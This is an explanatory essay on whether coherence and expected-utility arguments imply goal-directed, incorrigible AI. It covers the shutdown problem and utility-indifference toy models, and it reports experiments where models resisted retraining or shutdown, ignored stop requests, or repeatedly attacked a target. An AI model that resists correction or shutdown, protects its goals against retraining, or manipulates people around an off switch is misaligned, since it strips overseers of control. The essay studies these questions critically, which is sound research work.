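Bales was right to worry, because a short proof shows that any behaviour maximizes *some* utility function. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this proof to argue that even if every advanced AI maximized expected utility, we couldn't conclude that any of them would be goal-directed. Shah uses "goal-directed" in an intuitive sense, which covers agents that work towards similar results in different situations and gather resources on the way.

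### Eight histories

In the money pump with the three cups of coffee, an agent holds cup A and gets three offers in turn. Each time, it can pay a cent to swap its cup for the next one in the order A, C, B, A, or it can refuse. Three choices between two actions give 2³ = 8 possible histories. If the agent accepts every offer, we give that history a score of 1 and every other history 0.

| Offer 1 | Offer 2 | Offer 3 | Final cup | Cents paid | Score |
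|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | Accept | A | 3 | 1 |
| Accept | Accept | Refuse | B | 2 | 0 |
| Accept | Refuse | Accept | B | 2 | 0 |
| Refuse | Accept | Accept | B | 2 | 0 |
| Accept | Refuse | Refuse | C | 1 | 0 |
| Refuse | Accept | Refuse | C | 1 | 0 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Accept | C | 1 | 0 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | A | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a utility function gives a 1 to the history of what an agent actually did and a 0 to every other history. No history scores higher than the actual one, so the agent maximizes this function. If the agent had done something else, we would have given the 1 to that history instead. This works for any number of choices. If chance events happen between choices, we give a 1 to every history in which the agent does what it would do in each situation it reaches, so it is certain to score 1. An agent that acts at random maximizes a function that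 gives every history the same score.

The victim of a money pump therefore counts as a perfect utility maximizer, which is less absurd than it sounds. Someone who flies to Paris and back pays for two flights and ends up where they started, but the airline hasn't exploited them if they wanted the trip.

Shah's examples are a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". Both maximize some utility function, but neither seems to be pursuing a goal. Shah agrees that nobody would build such things on purpose, but points out that this is a fact about the people who build machines, not a consequence of a theorem. He adds that the twitching robot could be intelligent if it accurately predicted the effects of its actions but never used the predictions.

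Shah also asks us to imagine a world without chance, in which an AI can foresee everything. AI would be no safer there, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms about gambles would not apply. Little more than transitivity would be left, which requires that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. It would be very odd if we could infer from this that an AI will kill us.

### How the claim gets its content back

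If utility can be any function of complete histories, "this agent maximizes utility" is true of every agent, and we can't use it to predict what any of them will do. To get predictions, we have to restrict which functions count as utility functions.

We could require utility to depend only on the final state of the world, here the cup and the money the agent ends up with. The three histories that end with B and two cents spent must then have the same utility. Accepting every offer is still allowed, because the agent might want to be poorer. If we also assume that it prefers more money to less when the cup is the same, refusing every offer has higher utility than accepting every offer, however much it likes each cup. The claim now rules out one of the eight histories, the one that happened, so it is false of this agent. It can also be false of sensible agents. The traveller who returns from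 Paris is in the same place with less money, and someone who cares about keeping promises cares about what happened earlier as well as the present state.

Another restriction is to allow only simple utility functions. Specifying a function that singles out one history takes about as much information as listing everything the agent did, which could be a million bits for a million choices. "More money is better" stays the same length however many choices there are, and it predicts the next one. Shah expects that an agent with a utility function explicitly written inside it would usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple. But simplicity alone isn't enough to make an agent goal-directed, since a random number generator connected to some motors is simple too.

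We can also ask what the agent would do in other situations, and require one utility function to fit all the answers. For example, we can test whether our agent accepted the offers because it wants to be poorer by asking whether it would give away three cents for nothing. If it would strictly prefer to keep them, no utility function of cups and money fits both its refusal and its earlier trades. A utility function of complete histories would still fit both, because it can treat every situation as different from every other.

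People can easily defend the unrestricted claim and then draw conclusions from a restricted one. Suppose a speaker predicts that an AI will gather computing power because it maximizes utility and computing power helps with that. A critic describes a system that finishes its task and stops. If the speaker answers that this system must place a high value on stopping, then no behavior can count as a counterexample, as in Flew's "no true Scotsman" example. But the claim then gives us no reason to expect the next system to gather computing power.

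A defender of coherence arguments objected online that nobody had preferences about histories in mind. Developers often train AI systems by grading the outcomes they reach, which penalizes circular strategies and so would remove an agent's preference for circular trades. Somebody replied that this is a good argument, and that it supplies the premise Shah says is missing, namely that the agent cares about outcomes. That premise comes from how companies train AI systems, and a theorem about preferences couldn't have supplied it.

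### Grace on pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that Shah's argument proves less than people think. The first of her two objections is that a forecast needs probabilities. Shah's proof shows that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

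The second is that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a function that fits what it does. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week for a membership that is no better than the $5 one. Perhaps the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it really wants you to have a good membership and more money, and weighed the two inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

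According to Grace, such pressure can act in three ways. The agent may reform itself, its makers may correct it, or more coherent competitors may displace it. She expects a reformed agent to resemble its old self with fewer conflicts. If it used to value a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to end up wanting to twitch. It will also pursue its aims more forcefully, because it wastes less effort working against itself. Coherence would therefore tend to make the agent more goal-directed, and so increase the risk at least weakly.

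Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. She says we don't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She also concedes that it may not apply to something with no preferences.

Shah mostly accepted this. He agreed that if an agent already has goals in a weak sense, coherence arguments can help explain how it might come to have them in a strong sense. He objected to the earlier step from "intelligent" to "has goals in a weak sense", which he said doesn't follow from mathematics. He thought it questionable whether GPT-3, then a leading language model, cared about anything.

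Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to have the internal preferences that Grace relies on. In a footnote, she suggests that something might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, but Ngo pointed out that this again defines preferences by behaviour. He compared utility to the "health points" of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. Health points are clearly related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a surgeon who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go badly wrong. When someone answered that a points system for deciding which patients to treat first would be a great advance, Ngo agreed but said that it still wouldn't explain how livers work.

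Ngo's objection is serious for anyone who wants to explain how an AI thinks, but less serious for anyone who wants to forecast what it will do. The third restriction above concerns behaviour across a range of circumstances, and it already gives the claim content. If the gym program made the same mistake with phone contracts and train tickets, its users would have a reason to fix it, whether or not anyone could locate its preferences.

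### What a deep theory owes

In September 2021 Ngo asked Yudkowsky what successful predictions people had made using expected utility theory. Yudkowsky regards the theory as deep and bases some very confident forecasts on it. Ngo expected a deep theory to have produced insights in unexpected areas.

Yudkowsky answered that this rarely happens, because people have usually already made the same predictions for shallower reasons. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans enjoy sex. Everybody already knew that, but the theory also explains why we don't have a passion for rolling down hills instead. He did predict that if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they will look for another, and that an AI trained until it solves many new kinds of problem will tend to weigh outcomes by value and probability and allocate its resources accordingly. He then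 asked what novel prediction the notion of probability had ever led to. Ngo suggested applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as an example. Ngo thought this was better than nothing, but still unsatisfying.

In the comments, somebody offered a prediction about bacteria and said they hadn't seen any data on it. A bacterium can often turn substance A into B and also B into A, spending energy each time. The prediction is that we can assign values to the substances in a cell, including its energy supply, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Let *a* and *b* be the values of A and B, and let *e* be the value of the energy that each reaction uses. If both reactions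 run, we need

*a* + *e* ≤ *b* and *b* + *e* ≤ *a*.

Adding these inequalities gives 2*e* ≤ 0, which is impossible if energy is worth anything. So the cell should shut down one of the two reactions, depending on which substance is scarcer. Running both would drain its energy in the same way that the money pump drains an agent's money.

The commenter expected exceptions, for example where a cell burns energy to respond quickly to changes. But he said that if biologists investigated an exception and found that the waste served no purpose, it would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

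Yudkowsky later argued that Ngo was holding the theory to the wrong standard. He compared it to calculus, a tool that we don't expect to make predictions, rather than to Newton's law of gravity, which is an empirical claim. In his view, the sensible question about a tool is how we know it fits the case at hand. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the idea was clear enough to fit or fail to fit anything, and that successful predictions are good evidence of clarity.

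Yudkowsky is right that a piece of mathematics doesn't have to make a prediction. But a forecast about AI also needs a bridge premise connecting the mathematics to real systems, and that premise does have to make one. The commenter's example states which things have value and assumes that energy is one of them, so a biologist knows what to look for. "People want some things more than others" does none of this. The prediction about trained AI comes closer, but it needs a way to identify an AI's values without inferring them from whatever the AI does next.

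### Testing models without an answer key

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes tests of this kind for language models. The tests are based on representation theorems, which state that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some objective accounts for them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is one, but it concerns preferences over every possible lottery, so Andrews uses three results that apply to a finite set of answers. Researchers can invent as many choice problems as they like and check a model's answers against each other without knowing which answers are right.

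The first result, due to Bruno de Finetti, concerns probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. Someone sells it two bets, one on each outcome, that each pay 50 cents if won. At prices matching the model's probabilities, the seller collects 30 + 25 = 55 cents and pays out 50 whether or not it rains. Andrews proposes to measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, here 5 cents. This measure is zero exactly when the model's probabilities obey the laws of probability.

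The second result, Afriat's theorem, is about choices under a budget. Researchers give a model a budget, vary the prices, and look for cycles in which it buys basket A when it could have afforded basket B, then later buys B when A would have been cheaper. A standard index of consistency equals 1 when there are no such cycles. In a 2023 study that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997, higher than human subjects in comparable experiments. But the study used only two goods and fairly few budgets, and inconsistency is harder to avoid with more of both. The third result can be used to test beliefs and preferences together, by asking a model to invest in assets that pay out in different circumstances. As far as Andrews knows, nobody has run that test on a language model.

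These tests avoid Shah's problem because they restrict what utility can depend on. In the shopping test, utility depends only on what is in the basket, and more is better. If utility could also depend on when the model bought the basket, or if the model could be indifferent to everything, every set of purchases would pass.

A model that passes every test of coherence might still have a terrible objective. Andrews writes that "coherence is not enough" and that the objective behind a coherent model's choices could be anything.

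### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

The most discussed measurements come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They put each question in both orders and repeated it. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), chosen so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* came as close as possible to

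Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

This claim could have turned out false, because the utility model has to account for 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes with only two numbers per outcome. Mazeika and colleagues found that it predicted choices not used in the fitting more accurately for larger language models. They also looked for cycles among sets of three outcomes. A language model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of these sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sets contained a cycle.

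Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is well above chance, but the fitted utilities still leave many answers unexplained.

The question format limits what the results show about completeness. A model had to answer "A" or "B" even if it had no preference between the egg and the wedding album. Mazeika and colleagues treat confident, stable answers as a sign of completeness, but a model could also give a stable answer out of habit, without having a preference.

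The results also illustrate why coherence alone doesn't imply danger. The larger models were more coherent, but they also tended to be more strongly opposed to outcomes that would give them coercive power, with some exceptions. These are stated preferences, and a model may act differently during a task.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and argue that a better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a "ladder" of seven. They checked the ladders with another model and kept 100. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to some statement, it should also prefer a stronger version of the outcome to that statement.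 So moving up a ladder should never make the model less likely to choose the outcome.

Across 16 model configurations, this held for an average of 59.5 per cent of the comparisons. But when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the stronger one 97.3 per cent of the time. The table shows the share of comparisons without a reversal for models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

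| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did best in its family. Reasoning helped five of the six models and hurt the other.

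A model fails this measure if it chooses an outcome 10 times out of 20 and a slightly stronger version 9 times, but it passes if it rejects all seven versions every time, because its rate of choosing them never falls as they get stronger. Opus 4.6 may have scored well partly because it was indifferent to the differences between versions. Its choices hardly changed on average from the bottom of a ladder to the top. With reasoning on, it had the fewest reversals of all 16 configurations but also the fewest comparisons with a statistically reliable trend (58 per cent).

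The two studies can both be right. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 usually differ a great deal, as a kayak and an asteroid strike do, so a model can rank them consistently even if its preferences are rough. Neighbouring versions on a ladder differ much less, so comparing them exposes smaller inconsistencies. Together the results suggest that language models' preferences are consistent between very different outcomes but unreliable between similar ones. Andrews calls the finding that coherence emerges with scale "contested".

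### Systematic errors and a hot mess

An AI that reliably pursues the wrong goal makes the same kind of mistake again and again. An AI without a stable goal makes different mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind is more common, using the formula

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has an incoherence of 0, because all of its error is bias. If a clock is instead ten minutes fast half the time and ten minutes slow the other half, its average squared error is the same, but its incoherence is 1 because all of that error is variance.

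They gave science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety to models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and generally collected at least 30 answers to each question or task. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although about as accurate.

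Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

Incoherence, however, is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model becomes less erratic. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has 8 and 12. Incoherence rises from 40 to 60 per cent, although the larger model is both less erratic and less biased. The prediction also depends on whether errors on examination questions and programming tasks resemble those of an agent that works towards a goal for weeks, which these experiments didn't test.

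Mythos 5, a much more capable model than any of these, failed more systematically in one of Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments, attacking every time despite the evidence that its target was a real person. In the formula's terms, this failure was almost all bias. It shows that a capable model can make the same harmful choice repeatedly, which people can check for without settling whether the model maximizes anything. It doesn't show that Mythos 5 has one fixed scale of value, since an explicit instruction usually stopped it.

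## Whether intelligence rules out accepting correction

Mythos 5 usually obeyed an explicit instruction not to attack, which is a small example of corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let its developers correct, modify or shut it down. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect much more capable machines to have it. They give their reasons in "'Intelligent' (Usually) Implies 'Incorrigible'", part of the online resources for their 2025 book. Without "Usually", the title would look like a claim about what the words mean, like saying that "ophthalmologist" implies "doctor". *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post on LessWrong, reprints the argument, with a long discussion below it.

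According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Soares and colleagues originally wanted an agent that has a working off switch, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair its safety measures when they break, and preserves the programmers' control as the system develops.

### Three arguments under one title

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI protecting its goals to a person refusing a pill that would make them want to murder people. You would refuse the pill even though you would enjoy the murders afterwards, because you object to the murders themselves. They say that almost any goal similarly gives an AI a reason to protect it, on most reasonable ways of measuring a space of goals. This is also an argument from instrumental convergence, so it leaves open which goals training produces and how much an agent would give up to protect them.

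An AI whose only final goal is to be corrigible is an exception, because it has no reason to resist correction. The researcher Max Harms has developed this idea, and thinks a nearly corrigible AI might help its developers make it fully corrigible. A commenter on his post objects that an AI with a quite different goal could behave the same way during testing, so training might fail to tell the two apart. If so, the difficulty comes from how AIs are trained and doesn't follow from the idea of a goal.

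In the second argument, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the kind of thinking that solves hard problems will also find ways round the developers' restrictions. Solving hard problems means finding strategies that nobody anticipated and getting round whatever is in the way. But a good tax lawyer searches inventively for ways to reduce a client's bill without considering whether to bribe the inspector. Carlsmith hopes for AI systems that similarly reject any action that doesn't follow their instructions. Such an AI would obey an instruction now even if that led to its being shut down and so following fewer instructions in total.

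Carlsmith concedes that this is hard to combine with the determined pursuit of a distant result. The AI may find an equally harmful route that its rules don't cover. A rule with limited weight may also be outweighed by a large enough gain, while one with unlimited weight may make the AI too cautious to be useful. How much these problems matter depends on how many harmful routes are open to the AI and how strongly it wants the results, and we can't learn either from the meaning of "intelligent".

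The third argument comes from mathematics. Researchers at MIRI tried to describe a corrigible agent in very simple models, and they kept failing.

### A button and two scores

MIRI wanted an AI that would maximize one utility function, which rewards following the user's instructions, until somebody pressed a button, and then maximize another, which rewards shutting down with few side effects. The obvious solution, code that swaps the functions when somebody presses the button, gives the AI a reason to guard the button or delete the code. While the AI is maximizing the first function, it expects to score worse on that function if the swap happens.

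A better attempt gives the AI a single function, V, which equals U₁ if nobody ever presses the button and U₂ if somebody does. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the scores it expects in the two cases, and *p* the probability that somebody presses the button. The AI then expects

V = (1 − *p*)*u*₁ + *pu*₂.

Unless *u*₁ and *u*₂ are equal, it has a reason to change *p*.

| Situation | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | Expected V | What the AI prefers |
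|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 4 | 10 − 6*p* | That nobody presses the button |
| After multiplying U₂ by 2.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| After a setback | 3 | 10 | 3 + 7*p* | That somebody presses it |

Multiplying U₂ by 2.5 works as a repair only until the AI's prospects change. It doesn't change how the AI ranks ways of shutting down, but if a setback cuts *u*₁ to 3, the AI would rather be shut down, and it might frighten its users into pressing the button.

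Even in the middle row, the AI isn't fully corrigible. If it would lose 0.01 points by fitting a working button to a new robot, it will leave the button out, because it gains nothing from having one.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that rescaling again after a setback makes the AI act as if nobody could ever press the button, which gives it new and stranger reasons to frighten people. A commenter disagrees, saying that Armstrong's old proposal, utility indifference, with one known adjustment, solves the narrow problem of swapping U₁ for U₂. None of the mathematicians who attended MIRI's workshops on the problem found a really good solution, but Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that people have put far less effort into it than into string theory. The failures are some evidence that the problem is hard, but they don't prove that it has no solution.

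### Which agents the results cover

The calculation shows how an agent that maximizes V will treat its button. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about a wider class of agents, including some that don't maximize expected utility. Thornley assumes, among other things, that an agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. Agents that distinguish outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

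An agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley doesn't conclude from this that useful agents must resist shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness. An agent with complete preferences is neutral about shutdown only if it values a short life and a long one exactly equally. This is a "knife edge", because any small improvement to either would make the agent prefer it. An agent with incomplete preferences can stay neutral despite such improvements.

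Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length. Suppose such an agent likes paperclips. It always chooses six paperclips in ten days over five in ten days, but it chooses at random between five paperclips in ten days and six thousand in twenty. It therefore won't give up any paperclips to stay switched on. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. To train this behaviour, developers reduce the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses the same length of life. The method has worked for simple agents that collect coins on a grid.

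*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that such neutrality can make an agent forgo large gains. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 101 coins by extending it. An ordinary agent extends the game, while a neutral agent does so half the time and averages 51 coins. The proposal also covers only part of corrigibility. Between two lives of equal length, the agent still prefers the one with more paperclips, so it has a reason to resist having its goal changed while it runs, and developers would have to shut it down first.

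There may be other solutions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a dog that finds something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop, either because it wants to respect the request or because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. Thornley's theorems describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop. This solution requires an AI that cares enough about what people want, and whether training produces one is an empirical question. But the possibility shows that the theorems alone don't prove that a useful agent that accepts shutdown must have incomplete preferences.

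### "Usually" and "anti-natural"

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that corrigibility is difficult to achieve. They call it "anti-natural" because it runs counter to the machinery behind general intelligence. They think that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will probably spoil its capability, its corrigibility, or both. They also expect the concept could be useful to researchers many decades from now, which would make no sense if a corrigible superintelligence were a contradiction in terms.

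In a written conversation in 2021, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that "there is very very little which my model of intelligence rules out". He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, one could build even a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. When Ngo summarized him as saying that our alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected that this depended on what people went on to do and was "not an inevitability".

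The term "anti-natural" can still mislead readers. Harms dislikes it and takes it to mean only that corrigibility is opposed to the goals that are useful for nearly everything, such as survival. In that sense, corrigibility is anti-natural almost by definition, since it means accepting shutdown. That doesn't mean training will rarely produce it. Harms doesn't know which is stronger in practice, the pull of those goals or the tendency of a nearly corrigible AI to become more corrigible, and he can't see why Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure. He thinks people will have to test this, and that building a superintelligence to find out would be extremely risky.

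Some readers turn the claim into a definition. In the discussion of the post, one participant defended the toy models because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the best theory of rational agents we have. Another replied that this is true only if we define "rational" circularly, by the theory's own assumptions, which fit people, companies and language models badly. If "rational" means maximizing one fixed utility function, then a rational agent will usually resist a change to that function. Applying this conclusion to capable AIs requires the bridge premise that they will be rational in this sense, which the definition gives us no reason to believe.

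Yudkowsky had already complained that people who learn that expected utility maximizers resist correction simply propose an agent without explicit utilities. He compared them to inventors who think an engine can escape the laws of thermodynamics because it isn't the idealized engine in the textbook. In his view, anything that reliably gets results does so by approximating the ideal. The comparison is unfair because engineers have tested thermodynamics on engines of every kind, while nobody has tested whether every highly capable AI has to approximate a utility maximizer closely enough to resist correction.

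### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo suggested in 2021 that developers might build an AI that understands the world better than we do but is much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky replied that training a system to drive red cars very well also gives you something very close to a driver of blue cars, whether you wanted one or not, because the two skills have nearly everything in common. He thinks doing excellent science and taking over the world similarly draw on the same deep methods of solving problems.

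We accept the analogy for cars because we know that paint doesn't affect steering. The corresponding premise about AI is that the methods training finds for science are close to those needed for gaining power. Ngo doubted this, arguing that humans are good at seeking power partly because evolution rewarded them for it, whereas developers can train an AI on science while rewarding power-seeking much less. He also pointed to GPT-3, which could do some reasoning without acting much like an agent. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorized many shallow patterns. He argued that humans design cars without a part of the brain devoted to car design, which suggests that they use general methods.

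Even if the premise is true, the analogy is about what a system *can* do. Yudkowsky allows that one might try to train a driver that can drive blue cars but refuses to. A corrigible AI could likewise be fully able to evade its developers but unwilling to do so. The analogy explains why developers can't make an AI safe by leaving the dangerous ability out of its training, but Yudkowsky needs one of the other arguments to show that the refusal won't last.

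### What models do when people interrupt them

In experiments in 2024, Claude 3 Opus sometimes acted to protect its preferences after being told that its developers would retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that informed people had predicted this since the 2000s. The original study found almost no such behaviour in several smaller Claude models and presented this as evidence that the behaviour appears as models grow. But a follow-up study found that differences in ability mostly didn't explain why some models did this and others didn't. That suggests the behaviour depends heavily on how developers train a model.

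According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then made the instructions even clearer, and resistance disappeared in the three models they tested. They concluded that the models had been trying to finish their task. A Palisade researcher answers that confusion can't fully explain the resistance, because some models occasionally resisted even after very explicit instructions.

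The largest recent test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), inserted requests to stop into records of AI agents working on programming and other computer tasks, then asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check a signature to confirm that the request came from the authorized operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real software developers.

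The table shows the results for the set with the most failures. The last column is for a separate test, in which the request was a fake planted in the data that the model should have ignored.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
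| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 failed to stop in nearly a quarter of cases when it couldn't check who was asking, but always stopped when it could. It was also hard to fool. This looks more like caution about strangers than resistance to its developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped no matter who asked, which isn't what developers want from a corrigible system either.

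Some failures do fit Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. In the sessions with real developers, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, and in about a quarter of all failures the model said that the task came first. But the failure rate in those sessions was 1.4 per cent, so the model said this in fewer than 4 responses in 1,000. The tests also interrupted ordinary jobs, so the models had little to lose by stopping. Nor did the tests measure whether a model would let people change its goals.

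### Results that would count against each side

The critic who cited the follow-up study accuses pessimists of counting only the evidence that suits them. In the critic's account, pessimists say they predicted it when a model resists correction, but if another explanation turns up, they say their theory is about superintelligence and today's models are too stupid to test it. Carlsmith makes the same complaint more gently, saying that anyone who learns from the bad cases should also learn from the good ones.

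The critic also found an old Arbital page, probably by Yudkowsky, with a prediction that was easier to refute. It said that an AI would by default start looking for ways to avoid shutdown once it understood that it was a program on a computer that people could switch off. Current models can explain that this is their situation, and they nearly always stop when an authorized person asks. A defender replied that a clever model wouldn't resist when it had no chance of success, and that it may behave well because it knows that people are testing it. Both points are reasonable, but the second also applies to bad behaviour. If behaviour in tests isn't evidence of what a model really wants, Claude 3 Opus's resistance wasn't a confirmation.

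Yudkowsky and Soares do have a principled reason to discount good behaviour. An AI weak enough to test safely has no real chance to take over, but the AI that matters will have one. They compare this to making your colleague Bob the mock dictator of a town to learn how he would act with a real army. Bob's good conduct in the town is still some evidence, though weak, and it would be stronger if we had watched him through a series of jobs with increasing power.

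One commenter supposes that each time the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles, the training needed to keep it corrigible also doubles, while total training grows by only half. After ten doublings, corrigibility would take up about 18 times as large a share of training as it does now, since (2/1.5)¹⁰ ≈ 17.8. The commenter thinks companies could afford this. If researchers measured the share and found it flat or falling as models improved, including in tests the models couldn't recognize, that would count against the claim that intelligence works against correction. If the share rose much faster than the commenter supposes, or if the best models increasingly refused requests they had confirmed were genuine, optimists about corrigibility should change their minds.

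The mathematical argument could also be refuted. A fully specified design for an agent that swaps U₁ for U₂ on request, keeps its button working and builds the same button into its successors would remove the third argument for "usually". Thornley's proposal would face a serious problem if agents trained to be neutral about the length of their lives lost that neutrality as they became more capable. So far, researchers have tested that training only on simple agents.
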